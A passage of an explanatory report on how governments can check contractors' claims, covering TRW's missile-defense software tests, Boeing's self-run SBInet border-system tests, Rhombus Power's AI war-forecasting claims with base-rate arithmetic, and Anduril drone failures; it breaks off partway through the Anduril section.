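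The contractors wrote the April 1998 addendum in reply to questions from the project office, Nichols and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon's fraud investigators. Officials at the project office and Nichols told GAO that they already knew everything in it because the contractors had told them in late August 1997. Nobody could produce a record of that conversation. The project office's deputy manager said it had not passed the information on because it was responsible for Boeing's contract. The office regarded the problems as normal for an early test and easy to fix. An official elsewhere in the Pentagon who relied on the written reports would have waited more than seven months to learn that TRW's result was based on a third of the signals.

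Competition weakened oversight too. The project office limited its involvement for fear of helping one competitor more than the other. It left Boeing to supervise TRW, and Boeing told GAO that its contract required it only to check that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable.

### The expert team's review

Nichols tested TRW's software in 48 simulated attacks in 1997, and the software met Boeing's requirement in 45. Nichols cautioned that the attacks were simple and that it had given the software perfect reference data. The tests did not include the mix of decoys from the June flight, and Nichols did not run the software on the flight data. Nichols blamed limited resources, although its engineers told GAO that the work would have taken two weeks once they had all the information they needed.

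A fraud investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it worked for, so in 1998 the program office asked the Phase One Engineering Team, an existing advisory group, to review the software. The team's director chose five scientists from three federally funded research centers: the Aerospace Corporation, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They wrote their own programs to extract features and rank the objects, and got essentially the same results as TRW. In January 1999 they reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, with some weaknesses. They predicted that it would pick the right target in the first planned interception test if the objects deployed as expected.

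Separate programs produced the same ranking, so TRW is unlikely to have invented its result. But the team started from the one-third of the signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and it built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. If the contractors had selected or processed the data badly, the team would have repeated the error. A team member told GAO that using these data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with raw data or using improper reference data.

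Ghoshroy (2005), a technical analyst on GAO's review, disputed this in a letter to Representative Howard Berman, who had requested the review with Senator Charles Grassley. He wrote that Schwartz had alleged that the contractors changed the reference data between the two August reports, and that the GAO staff had found she was right about unexplained changes. TRW's explanations for differences between those reports included a mislabeled chart and a shorter time period, and the expert team had accepted them.

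Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the team members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. They recommended panels that include both supporters and critics. The program office replied that it wanted people who already understood the subject, and that federal rules required the centers to be objective. Postol accused Lincoln Laboratory of covering up evidence, and MIT was investigating his complaint by January 2003, according to Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003). The investigation is not evidence of a cover-up. Even if every team member was impartial, the team's findings are limited because it relied on the contractors' data.

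### What GAO did and did not conclude

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the flight's key results and limitations to the project office between August 1997 and April 1998. It criticized undefined words such as "success" and "excellent", which readers could misunderstand. It also concluded that neither Nichols nor the expert team had proved or disproved TRW's claim that the software picked out the warhead. The auditors did not rerun the software themselves, because they lacked the engineers and computers.

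GAO did not decide whether the contractors had made false claims. Ghoshroy wrote that Berman had asked whether TRW had falsified or covered up test data, and that GAO's lawyers changed the question to whether the contractors had disclosed the key results. He called the published report heavily biased in favor of the contractors and doubted that the undocumented August conversation took place.

GAO (2006) replied that it had changed the question because of its long-standing policy against intervening in matters before the courts, and that it should not have accepted the original request. It also said that it had relied mainly on written disclosures and had found no concrete evidence that the contractors intentionally hid key results. Ghoshroy had signed off on the report, the other senior technical staff all disagreed with him, and three internal reviews did not substantiate his allegations.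 He answered that he had little choice about signing and that the reviews had not examined the substance.

The 2002 finding does not support TRW's claim under either side's account, because a company can tell its customer about every flaw in a test and still draw too strong a conclusion from it.

### The lawsuit and state secrets

Under the False Claims Act, the Justice Department can take over a whistleblower's suit or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. In March 1999 the department declined to join Schwartz's suit. It relied mainly on the reviews by Nichols and the expert team, but also considered a letter from the Army command that managed the contract. The command wrote that the Army did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims, partly because a research contract that reimburses costs requires only the contractor's "best efforts". An exaggerated test report may not make a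 bill false if the government is paying for effort. Army legal officials told GAO that fewer than 10% of whistleblower suits under the act succeed without the department's help.

Schwartz continued the suit alone, and in February 2003 the department asked the court to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege, without addressing whether her allegations were true. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) describes this as a doctrine developed by the Supreme Court that protects sensitive national security information from disclosure in civil lawsuits. The government had a serious reason to invoke it, since an attacker would benefit from knowing which features the sensor used to recognize a warhead.

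Berman and Grassley, who had sponsored the 1986 amendments that strengthened the act, objected. They argued in *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, 2003) that a court could safely hear at least some of the allegations, because GAO had published an unclassified report on the same events after the Pentagon reviewed it. By 2006 GAO was describing the litigation as over, and no court appears to have ruled on whether TRW's claims were false.

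Schwartz had also sued Raytheon, alleging that it falsely claimed to have met a contract's requirements. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of that suit in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) because she had not shown that the parties could litigate it without privileged material. The Congressional Research Service (2011) found that the government had invoked the privilege in a significant number of cases involving claims against its contractors.

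The Justice Department had two favorable technical reviews when it stayed out of the lawsuit in 1999, so secrecy does not explain its decision. But secrecy did threaten the last public way to check those reviews, a trial that could have forced both sides to explain the excluded data. Because secrecy may prevent a whistleblower with a sound case from ever presenting it, the tests that the government runs before a lawsuit are more important.

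### Tuned to the expected targets

The software could be unreliable even if nobody had lied about it. The expert team called it fragile because it was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched the signals from the real objects.

A simplified example with one feature shows why. The engineers expect a warhead to measure 10 on some scale and a balloon to measure 14. The sensor's typical error (one standard deviation) is 1, and the software labels anything below 12 a warhead, so it labels each object correctly about 98% of the time. If the balloon inflates only partly and measures 11, the software will call it a warhead 84% of the time. If the sensor's typical error doubles to 2, accuracy on the expected objects falls to 84%.

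In the 1997 flight, one balloon inflated only partly. An enemy can also deliberately change how its decoys look, in ways engineers may not be able to predict.

The contractors reported in December 1997 that the object rising in the ranking might become the chosen target in a later test. TRW changed the model that generated the reference data, and the software then gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Fixing faults this way is a normal part of development, but the engineers chose the fix after seeing the flight data, so they need a new flight to learn whether it works in general. Ghoshroy wrote that the government was supposed to control the reference data but exercised very little control over what the contractors used after the flight.

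Software that guessed at random among nine objects would pick the mock warhead in one flight out of nine. If analysts tried five independent combinations of time period and reference data and reported only the best result, random guessing would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. There is no evidence that TRW did this, but the buyer could have ruled it out by choosing the data and the method before launch.

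The contractors' best defense is that the Pentagon had asked for software to handle the simple attacks it expected from "nations of concern" before 2010. The decoys in the June flight were more complex than those attacks would include. Michael Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably differ in the infrared, but cautioned that engineers might not be able to predict the differences. Postol argued that the objects in the flight showed no differences the sensor could use. GAO noted that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claim that the objects showed usable differences.

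The program then made its tests easier. It had planned to use the same nine objects in the first two interception attempts but used only the mock warhead and one large balloon. Postol alleged that this hid the sensor's weakness. Program officials told GAO that they were following an expert panel's advice to show that a vehicle could hit a simple target before adding decoys, which is a sensible order. Raytheon had wanted to keep all nine objects. Boeing and TRW had recommended four, partly because with more objects, one was more likely to look different from what they expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* accepted that simplified tests might suit an early program but cautioned that they showed little about performance in realistic conditions.

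TRW's software never underwent the interception test that the expert team had predicted it would pass. In April 1998 Boeing became the lead systems integrator for the whole missile-defense program, so it would choose between Raytheon's kill vehicle and its own. Employees on Boeing's kill-vehicle team then misused a confidential Raytheon plan for testing software, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003). Raytheon rejected Boeing's proposals for repairing the competition, and in about December 1998 Boeing selected Raytheon's vehicle with the Pentagon's agreement. By then the government had spent about $400 million on each vehicle, and the official responsible chose between them without a formal technical comparison.

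## The SBInet border system: an integrator and its tests

When Boeing chose between Raytheon's kill vehicle and its own in 1998, it was the missile-defense program's lead systems integrator, hired by the government to run the program as well as to join the parts. Such a company may help write the requirements, choose and manage the suppliers, and test the result, according to *Defense Acquisition*, a Congressional Research Service report (Grasso, 2010). The model became popular with that missile-defense contract, according to Washington Technology's *Troubled waters* (2007), and the Army, the Coast Guard and the Department of Homeland Security later adopted it.

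Agencies wanted integrators because they lacked the staff to run such programs themselves. The Pentagon had cut its acquisition workforce by more than half between 1994 and 2005. Supporters of using integrators also argued that companies understood fast-moving commercial technology better than officials did. But a company that helps write the requirements can favor its own products, and one that tests its own work has a reason to pass it.

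### Future Combat Systems and the limits Congress set

In 2003 the Army hired Boeing as integrator for Future Combat Systems, and Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to help. The Army planned to develop 14 major weapon systems and the network linking them in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. GAO found in 2007 that the integrator's representatives outnumbered the Army's 28 to 1 on the team building the network. With the Army's approval, Boeing was also writing the software that every other part had to work with, and a separate Boeing unit had won the subcontract for the soldiers' displays. The integrator also helped lead the organization that would test the prototypes. A later version of the contract barred both companies from winning any more subcontracts. The Pentagon told GAO that the relationship was typical of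 major programs, but GAO disagreed.

The Pentagon canceled the program in June 2009. By then the Army had spent an estimated $18 billion, and GAO reported that nobody yet knew whether the concept would work. The estimated total cost had risen from about $90 billion to $159 billion, and the expected software had grown from 34 million lines of code to more than 114 million. The integrator model was only part of the problem. The program had also started with immature technologies, and its lightly armored vehicles relied on better information for protection. Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought this design ignored the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan.

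Congress had already restricted the model by then. *209.570-2 Policy*, a section of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules (DFARS), bars a lead systems integrator on a major system from having a direct financial interest in building any part of it, with a few exceptions. DFARS also bars the Pentagon from awarding new integrator contracts for a major system to any company that was not already doing that job on the system before January 28, 2008. Neither rule applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which had hired Boeing for a border project in 2006.

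### What the border system was supposed to do

SBInet, short for Secure Border Initiative Network, was meant to be a "virtual fence". Radars on towers would detect movement, and sensors in the ground would pick up the heat and vibration of footsteps. An operator would point a camera at the spot to see whether a person, a vehicle or an animal was there. Software would combine this information into one picture for command centers and agents' vehicles. Boeing was to design, produce, test, install and maintain the system under a contract that Washington Technology valued at about $8 billion.

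Boeing first built a prototype along 28 miles of the Arizona border for about $21 million. It took eight months longer than planned because the cameras and radars did not work properly with the software. The department accepted it in early 2008, although it did not fully meet expectations.

GAO's *Secure Border Initiative*, an audit published in May 2010, detailed how the plans for the full system then shrank. The department had planned to cover the whole 1,989-mile southwest border by early 2009, but it later moved the date to 2016. In September 2008, the first stage was to cover 655 miles at an expected cost of about $1.3 billion. By December, the planned coverage had fallen to 387 miles. The first two sites, near Tucson and Ajo in Arizona, covered 53 miles.

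Officials also lowered the performance they required, and the equipment fell short of other requirements:

| Measure | Original requirement | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of detecting a target | 95% | 70% (new requirement) |
| Chance of identifying a detected target | 95% | 70% (new requirement) |
| Share of time in working order | 95% | 85% (new requirement) |
| Radar range | 20 km | 10 km at most (tests) |
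| Range at which day cameras can identify people | 10 km | 5 km (users' assessment) |
| Laser range finder | 10 km | Under 2 km (users' assessment) |

The system had to detect a person before it could identify one, and the required chance of doing both fell from about 90% to 49%. The system was also allowed to be out of order for almost 55 days a year, up from about 18, not counting planned maintenance.

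Between October 2008 and September 2009, the number of detailed requirements for the system's components fell from 1,286 to 880. Some of these cuts were harmless. Officials said they had removed duplicates and badly written requirements, and the department dropped many others when it sensibly decided to use its existing network instead of one designed by Boeing. But officials also let Boeing install radar that could not tell people from vehicles, as it was supposed to, and ground sensors that could not tell people from animals.

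### How Boeing tested its own system

GAO's earlier audit, *Secure Border Initiative* (January 2010), examined Boeing's tests of nine components in late 2008 and of the combined system around the end of that year. Boeing wrote the test plans and procedures, and its staff ran the tests while government employees watched. The department's program office was supposed to review the documents first, but its reviewers told GAO that they had too little time and no detailed criteria for judging them. They did not review one of the plans before its test, and officials skipped some rehearsals to save time.

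One SBInet test plan matched 28 of its 100 requirements with the wrong tests. GAO estimated from a random sample of 60 of the 251 component tests that only about a third listed the inputs a tester would need. Without those inputs, results are hard to reproduce.

Testers then changed the procedures while they were running them. They altered the procedures for all 12 whole-system tests and 211 of 299 component tests, or 72% overall. Some changes were trivial, such as correcting the color of an indicator light or adding an instruction to click "OK". In other cases, testers rewrote the whole procedure by hand. In one test, they crossed out the step for confirming that the system had received the sensors' detections and wrote that the sensors had not been tested.

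Eight of the ten test plans had no rules for making such changes. Officials told GAO that, under an unwritten understanding with Boeing, testers could fix typing errors, add missing steps or make technical adjustments if Boeing's quality officer and the government witness approved first. GAO found that testers generally followed this process, but that some of the approved changes still seemed inappropriate. In April 2009 the program office wrote to Boeing that changes to the whole-system tests "appeared to be designed to pass the test".

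The clearest example came from a separate contractor the program office hired to check the testing. In one component test, testers cut the radar's scanning time and limited the scan to a small area chosen in advance. They ignored everything outside that area and recorded a pass.

### Why changing a test weakens the result

Passing a test is evidence that a system works only if a faulty system would probably have failed. Suppose half of all components work, and a fixed test passes 95% of the working ones and 20% of the faulty ones. A component that passes then has an 83% chance of working. If testers can adjust the procedure as they go, so that 80% of faulty components also pass, that chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% before the test.

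Testers on site also see how the equipment is behaving before they propose a change to a test step. Even honest testers are more likely to question a step the system is failing than one it passes easily. The missile-defense contractors had a similar problem with the 1997 flight, when they chose which data to analyze after collecting them.

SBInet testers sometimes also changed which requirements a test was meant to check. An official who later read that a requirement had passed would have needed the handwritten log to learn what had happened.

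When a procedure contains a mistake, testers should stop, correct it, get the correction approved by someone who gains nothing from a pass, and rerun the test from the beginning. Customs and Border Protection, the Homeland Security agency in charge of SBInet, admitted that there had been too many changes but told GAO that the changes to the whole-system tests were largely procedural and "did not affect the verification activity". That may be true of many of them. Testers altered 72% of the tests, but GAO did not count how many of the changes were serious, so we don't know what share of the tests became easier to pass. Randolph Hite, who directed the audit, told a House hearing in March 2010 that the number and nature of the changes cast doubt on whether the testing was sufficient, according to Biesecker in Defense Daily.

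### A growing list of defects

From March 2008 to July 2009, testers recorded 1,333 defects. Testing is meant to find faults, and Hite said at the hearing that the tests were doing this, but new defects were generally appearing faster than Boeing fixed old ones. Hundreds remained unresolved at the time of GAO's January audit, when the department expected to accept the system within weeks.

Nobody could say how serious the backlog of defects was, because about 60% of them had no priority. The program office left the ranking to Boeing, which regularly ranked only software defects.

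Five faults from the whole-system tests were serious enough for the department to postpone installing equipment:

- A circuit breaker on the radar kept tripping.
- Operators' workstations often crashed.
- Towers swayed too much in bad weather.
- The radar reported false detections in bad weather.
- Camera images were blurry.

Officials said in May 2009 that they had fixed or worked around all five. The radar workaround was a way to reset the circuit breaker remotely, without driving out to the tower. In October, engineers were still testing a fix for the underlying fault, which occasionally disabled the system. Officials told GAO that Boeing's first attempts to find the cause had been inadequate but that its work had since improved.

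Border Patrol agents tried the system for a week in spring 2009 and compared it with equipment they already had. They thought the software that combined the data was a significant improvement, but the new cameras had only half the range of those on their existing mobile units. Program officials attributed some of the complaints to unfamiliarity with the system. The Border Patrol replied that the agents' concerns were relevant because they had received two days of training and had used the older equipment.

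This was the only test by users before the planned acceptance. Boeing would again run the last test before the department accepted the system. The operational tests, which involved an independent Army team, would come afterwards, so any serious problem they uncovered would be in a system the department had already accepted.

By March 2010 Boeing had collected about $615 million, and the government had spent more than $200 million on internal program costs, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog criticizes Homeland Security's IT management of border initiative* (2010). That month the Department of Homeland Security cut off funding until it could review the project, as Dark Reading's *GAO* (2010) reported. In April, GAO found that the promised capabilities were still not operational. The department canceled SBInet in January 2011, when it covered only 53 miles in Arizona.

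### Who overstated what

The government made many of the largest promises. Homeland Security officials set the 95% targets, and the program's executive director later explained the reductions by saying that officials had not understood their needs well enough when they set the targets. An independent review within the department had found some of the basic requirements unaffordable and impossible to verify. In September 2008, GAO could not establish what the system would include or when and where the department would install it. Officials had not estimated the benefits of the first stage. Like the military services, which have to persuade Congress to pay for weapons, the department had its own reasons to promise a lot.

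Officials also blamed the testing problems on an aggressive schedule and on ambiguous requirements, which testers read differently from the people who had written the procedures. But the government had chosen the schedule. Ralph Basham, the head of the border agency, had told a House hearing in September 2008 that the agency was in no hurry to deploy the system, according to The Washington Times (2008). The department called GAO's January audit factually sound. It accepted three of the four recommendations in full, but the fourth only in part because it wanted to put the new test criteria in different documents.

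GAO interviewed Boeing's representatives but did not publish a reply from the company. The audits contain several points in Boeing's favor. The government's witnesses approved the changes to the tests, and the requirements kept changing. The department could also let Boeing deliver a component that missed a requirement if Boeing requested a formal waiver or deviation. Boeing disclosed the shortfall to the department in writing whenever it made such a request.

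The overstatement most clearly traceable to Boeing is in the test results. Recording a pass for a radar that had scanned only a small, preselected area suggested the test had shown more than it did, whatever the testers intended. GAO did not accuse Boeing of deception, and the program office shares responsibility because its witnesses were there to prevent this. But Boeing wrote the procedures, ran the tests and kept the list of defects, so the office depended on the company for most of what it knew about the company's work.

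The radar reached only half of its required range, and it is harder to say who was to blame for that. The manufacturer may have exaggerated, or officials may have asked for more than any product on the market could do. Boeing had run early, informal tests, without a government witness, to check whether the components it bought matched their makers' specifications. Comparing the results with those specifications could show which explanation is right.

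## Rhombus Power: selling predictions of war

Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells predictions of war to the US government and its allies. Its software searches public data for signs of what an adversary is about to do. These predictions are much harder for a buyer to check than a radar's range, because wars are rare and the company can choose which of its forecasts to talk about.

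On October 29, 2026, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published the journalist Kyle Rempfer's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. Rempfer compared Rhombus's sales pitch with emails, military assessments and the accounts of officials and former employees, and reported that the company had often failed to deliver what it advertised. By then Rhombus had done classified work, signed a contract worth up to $200 million and won a multiyear foreign military sale that American taxpayers were financing.

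### The Ukraine forecast and its versions

Rhombus said its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who advises the company, said in 2023 that it was also helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. But its best-known claim concerns Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and there are several versions of it:

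- Anshu Roy, the founder and chief executive, said that his team had warned of the invasion in late 2021, months before it happened, according to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023).
- Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that Rhombus had predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty, for an unnamed government client.
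- In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*, from June 2025, the 80% applied to when the invasion would begin, and the prediction was right to within a day.
- Roy has also said that the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day", and he told Ukraine's defense minister in a letter that it was "accurate within 12 hours", POGO found.

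Forecasting an 80% chance that Russia will invade on a particular day is far harder than forecasting an 80% chance that it will invade at some point. The versions may still be compatible. The software could have predicted in October 2021 that Russia would invade and produced a date only in February, and people retelling the story could have merged the two predictions. But "months in advance almost to the day" describes a single forecast that was both early and exact. Rhombus could support that claim by releasing the forecast with proof of when it was made.

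The number of dates the software had produced would also matter. If Russia were certain to invade within 180 days, one random guess at the date would have less than a 2% chance of landing within a day of the right answer, so a single correct forecast would be strong evidence of skill. If the software instead produced a new date every week for six months, the 26 dates would together cover 78 of the 180 days, and one would be that close by luck about 43% of the time.

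Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the company had predicted the invasion better than the US national security apparatus, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The US government also warned publicly of an invasion before it began, so testing this claim would require comparing dated warnings from both the company and the government. It would also help to know what the software forecast in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and did not invade.

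Roy's account of the method is plausible. He told The National that the software detected unusual activity at strategically important places, used public data to identify the people there, and found buying patterns that suggested they were preparing for a long stay. The software draws on more than 5,000 data streams in 250 languages, according to Bajak. Such signs can show that an army is getting ready, but they reveal less about whether its leader will give the order. Roy also said that the findings had to be interpreted in context, so analysts may deserve some of the credit, and a customer without good analysts may get worse results.

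Roy credited the forecast to a platform called Guardian. By 2025, Guardian was the name of a tool that helps Pentagon staff plan budgets, and Rhombus was selling its predictions under the name Ambient. A buyer should therefore ask how much of the system that made the 2021 forecast is in Ambient.

### Advisers and introductions

About a dozen prominent national security figures lent their names to Rhombus. Former generals and political insiders introduced Roy to officials and praised his products. WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that Flournoy founded with future secretary of state Antony Blinken and others, helped the company pitch directly to senior officers, according to emails that POGO reviewed. When a lucrative deal was in jeopardy, Roy wrote to Flournoy, "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM" (Special Operations Command), and suggested that she talk to its commander.

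Critics call this kind of work "shadow lobbying". Registered lobbyists have to update their disclosures four times a year. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Rhombus Power* lists two for the company, one of them a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Consultants who offer strategic advice may not have to file anything. Rempfer said in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that he thought officials found a "strategic adviser" less alarming. The company has been open about wanting access to officials. Its job advertisement *Head of Strategic Growth* lists duties that include helping "to open doors, facilitate introductions" and advising ministers and intelligence directors.

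Introductions are a normal part of selling to the military, and a small company with an unfamiliar product might never reach a commander without one. But military officials warned Rhombus personnel, including Roy, several times to stop sidestepping official contracting channels. Staff from at least one command believed the company was trying to use its relationships with senior leaders to paper over product failures.

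The staff may be wrong about the company's motives, but their warnings still matter because contracting officers are the people who can write a test into the contract. A commander who has seen a good demonstration and heard praise from a respected former colleague may press them to leave the test out.

The Ukraine claim also helped create demand for products like Ambient. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. Its *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) attributed the growing interest in AI warning systems partly to reports that commercial AI had predicted events leading up to the invasion. In the same month, SCSP (2025) announced that Rhombus would be the lead sponsor of its AI+ Expo in Washington. There is no evidence that the sponsorship influenced the report. But an official who saw the story in a think-tank report, a magazine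 essay and a television interview might count them as three confirmations, when all three could have originated with the company.

### Evidence for and against the product

POGO found that Rhombus often fell short. The military assessments behind that finding should carry the most weight, since the military had no obvious reason to want the product to fail. Former employees know the product well but may have grievances.

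One of them, a former vice president, sued Rhombus in summer 2026. The suit accuses the company of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of open-source intelligence products, which use only publicly available information, that it sold overseas. If the second allegation is true, customers may have seen results that public data alone could not produce. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the allegations. A trial could test both accounts, but the government might object to a trial involving classified information, as it did when it invoked the state secrets privilege in the suit against TRW.

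In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency hired Rhombus to trace the Chinese fentanyl trade. Compared with human analysts working alone, the project identified twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious business. Brian Drake, who coordinated it for the agency, told Bajak that this would have been impossible without AI. The result is good evidence that the software can search widely but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a longer list of suspects may also contain more innocent people.

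The other example is Raven Sentry, a model that warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Gradient Consulting's *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* credits Rhombus with building it, though Rhombus is Gradient's client. In *Raven Sentry*, Spahr (2024), who took part in the project as an Army officer, explained how the model worked.

Analysts and engineers trained the model on three databases of past attacks and then had it monitor commercial satellite images, news and social media. Unusual movement along a known insurgent route, for example, raised the model's risk estimate for that area, as did conditions that had favored earlier attacks, such as dry weather and little moonlight. A warning usually required several such signs, and analysts then checked it against other intelligence.

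In October 2020 the analysts put Raven Sentry's accuracy at about 70%. To interpret that figure, a buyer needs to know how often attacks happen. One warning said that insurgents would probably attack the provincial center in Jalalabad between July 1 and July 12. If attacks on a center come at random about once a month, a 12-day warning like this one will come true by chance about a third of the time.

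### What 78% accuracy could mean

Roy gave a similar figure for Ambient in an April 2025 interview with SCSP. He said it made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78%) were accurate, The New Republic reported.

Suppose each prediction answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether North Korea would launch a missile in a given week, and the event happened in 20% of cases. Somebody who always forecast "no event", without looking at any data, would get 80% of the 32,000 predictions right. That is 25,600, more than Ambient got right.

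If instead all 32,000 were predictions that a particular event would happen, and such events happen 5% of the time, random guessing would get only about 1,600 right, and 25,000 would be extraordinary. Roy's two numbers are consistent with both cases, so they can't show whether Ambient is any good.

The total also works out at almost 90 predictions a day. Somebody had to decide whether each one came true, and a vague forecast, such as "rising tension near the border", is easy to count as a success. With 25,000 successes to choose from, a company could fill a presentation with impressive examples even if its software did no better than guessing. At the 2025 expo, Rhombus invited visitors to watch slideshows of case studies about its predictions on virtual-reality headsets.

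### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Invasions are much rarer than one case in five. Suppose the event happens in 1% of cases, and the software detects 90% of the events but also raises an alarm in 10% of the cases where nothing happens. In 10,000 cases the results would be:

| | Event happens | Nothing happens | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
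| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are real, yet the seller could truthfully advertise that the software catches 90% of events and is right 90% of the time. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

The software is more useful than always forecasting "no event", even though that forecast would be right 99% of the time here. The chance of an event is 1% overall, but 8% after an alarm and about 0.1% without one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare forecasters of rare events, because it can rank a useful forecaster below one that never predicts an event.

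How many false alarms a buyer can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. Raven Sentry's team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, because analysts used a warning only to decide where to look. The same error rate would be intolerable if commanders responded by attacking missiles before launch, which military planners call "left of launch". The New Republic argues that AI warning systems are making such attacks more likely and that 78% accuracy might not be high enough for them.

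A correct forecast that nothing will happen can also be valuable. Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. Because a prediction of no escalation is nearly always right, the value of this forecast depends on whether other analysts were seriously worried at the time.

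### A record that would settle the question

Rhombus could show how good its forecasts are by giving them to the buyer before the events. Each forecast would need to specify an event, a place, a period and a probability. The buyer could keep secret forecasts on a classified network. Someone outside the company would then score every forecast and count the events the software missed.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For each forecast, the scorer takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. An 80% forecast of an invasion that happens scores 0.04, which is very good. But if the software had given 80% to ten possible invasions and only one had happened, its average would be 0.58. A forecaster who gave 10% to each of the same ten would score 0.09.

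The software should also have to beat a simple baseline. According to Conflict Forecast, an academic project that predicts violence from news articles, about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of the end of an earlier conflict in the same country. A rule that forecasts another conflict wherever one has recently ended would catch most of them. New wars in peaceful countries are extremely rare, and researchers call predicting them the "hard problem". Buyers could test the software sooner by scoring its forecasts of frequent events, such as missile launches, although success with launches would not prove that it can predict invasions.

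Tests on past events are less convincing. In April 2023 Conflict Forecast recorded a surge of discussion about military activity in Russian media. One of its researchers later said that this might have signaled the mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group that June. The caution was warranted, because after an event people can nearly always find something that seems to have pointed to it. Also, a language model trained on text written after February 2022 may already contain the outcome it is supposed to predict.

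The best objection to scoring forecasts is that a warning can change the outcome. If the United States responds to a correct forecast by deterring the attack, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Scorers can address much of this problem by recording which warnings led to action and scoring those separately. They can also have the software forecast earlier steps, such as troop movements, that a warning is less likely to prevent.

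Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak she doubted that any president would accept a warning that intelligence officers could explain only by citing a black box. A good record would give the officers a better answer, because they could also say how often the black box had been right about similar events and how often it had raised a false alarm.

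## Anduril's drones and drone boats: test failures and company claims

A buyer can check a drone more easily than a prediction of war, because each flight ends within hours and witnesses can see whether it worked. But a few flights are weak evidence of how later ones will go, and often only the company has a full record of them. In late November 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported failures of Anduril's drones and software. The company replied that failures are how it develops weapons quickly.

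### The claims for Altius and Ghost

Altius is a winged drone that can carry cameras or explosives. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Anduril described it as battle-ready, and that the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2025 the Air Force released an Altius from an aircraft over Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to the ground in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters took both accounts from an Air Force test summary.

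On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it was buying more Altius drones for up to $50 million. Officials had presumably agreed to the purchase before they saw the result, so the timing looks worse than it is. The purchase was part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", which is reasonable for a drone still in development but fits poorly with the description "battle-ready".

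Reports from Ukraine about Anduril's Altius drones conflict. Soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Yet in March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more, and its Defence Ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. The two services may have flown different versions in different conditions. Luckey's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars could also be true, because a few hits on expensive equipment would add up to that much even if most of the drones missed. Ukraine's armed forces keep such results secret, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

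Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, small helicopter-like reconnaissance drones, which had trouble with Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril said everyone had problems with jamming at the time. It delivered a redesigned model, Ghost X, in December 2023.

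In January 2025 an Anduril Ghost X drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault. A spokesman for the Army's 10th Mountain Division, which took part in the exercise and has used the drone, told Reuters that Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions but needed better power management in extreme cold.

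### Boats from one company, software from another

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. According to the Journal's account, reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected commands and automatically idled, making them a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped.

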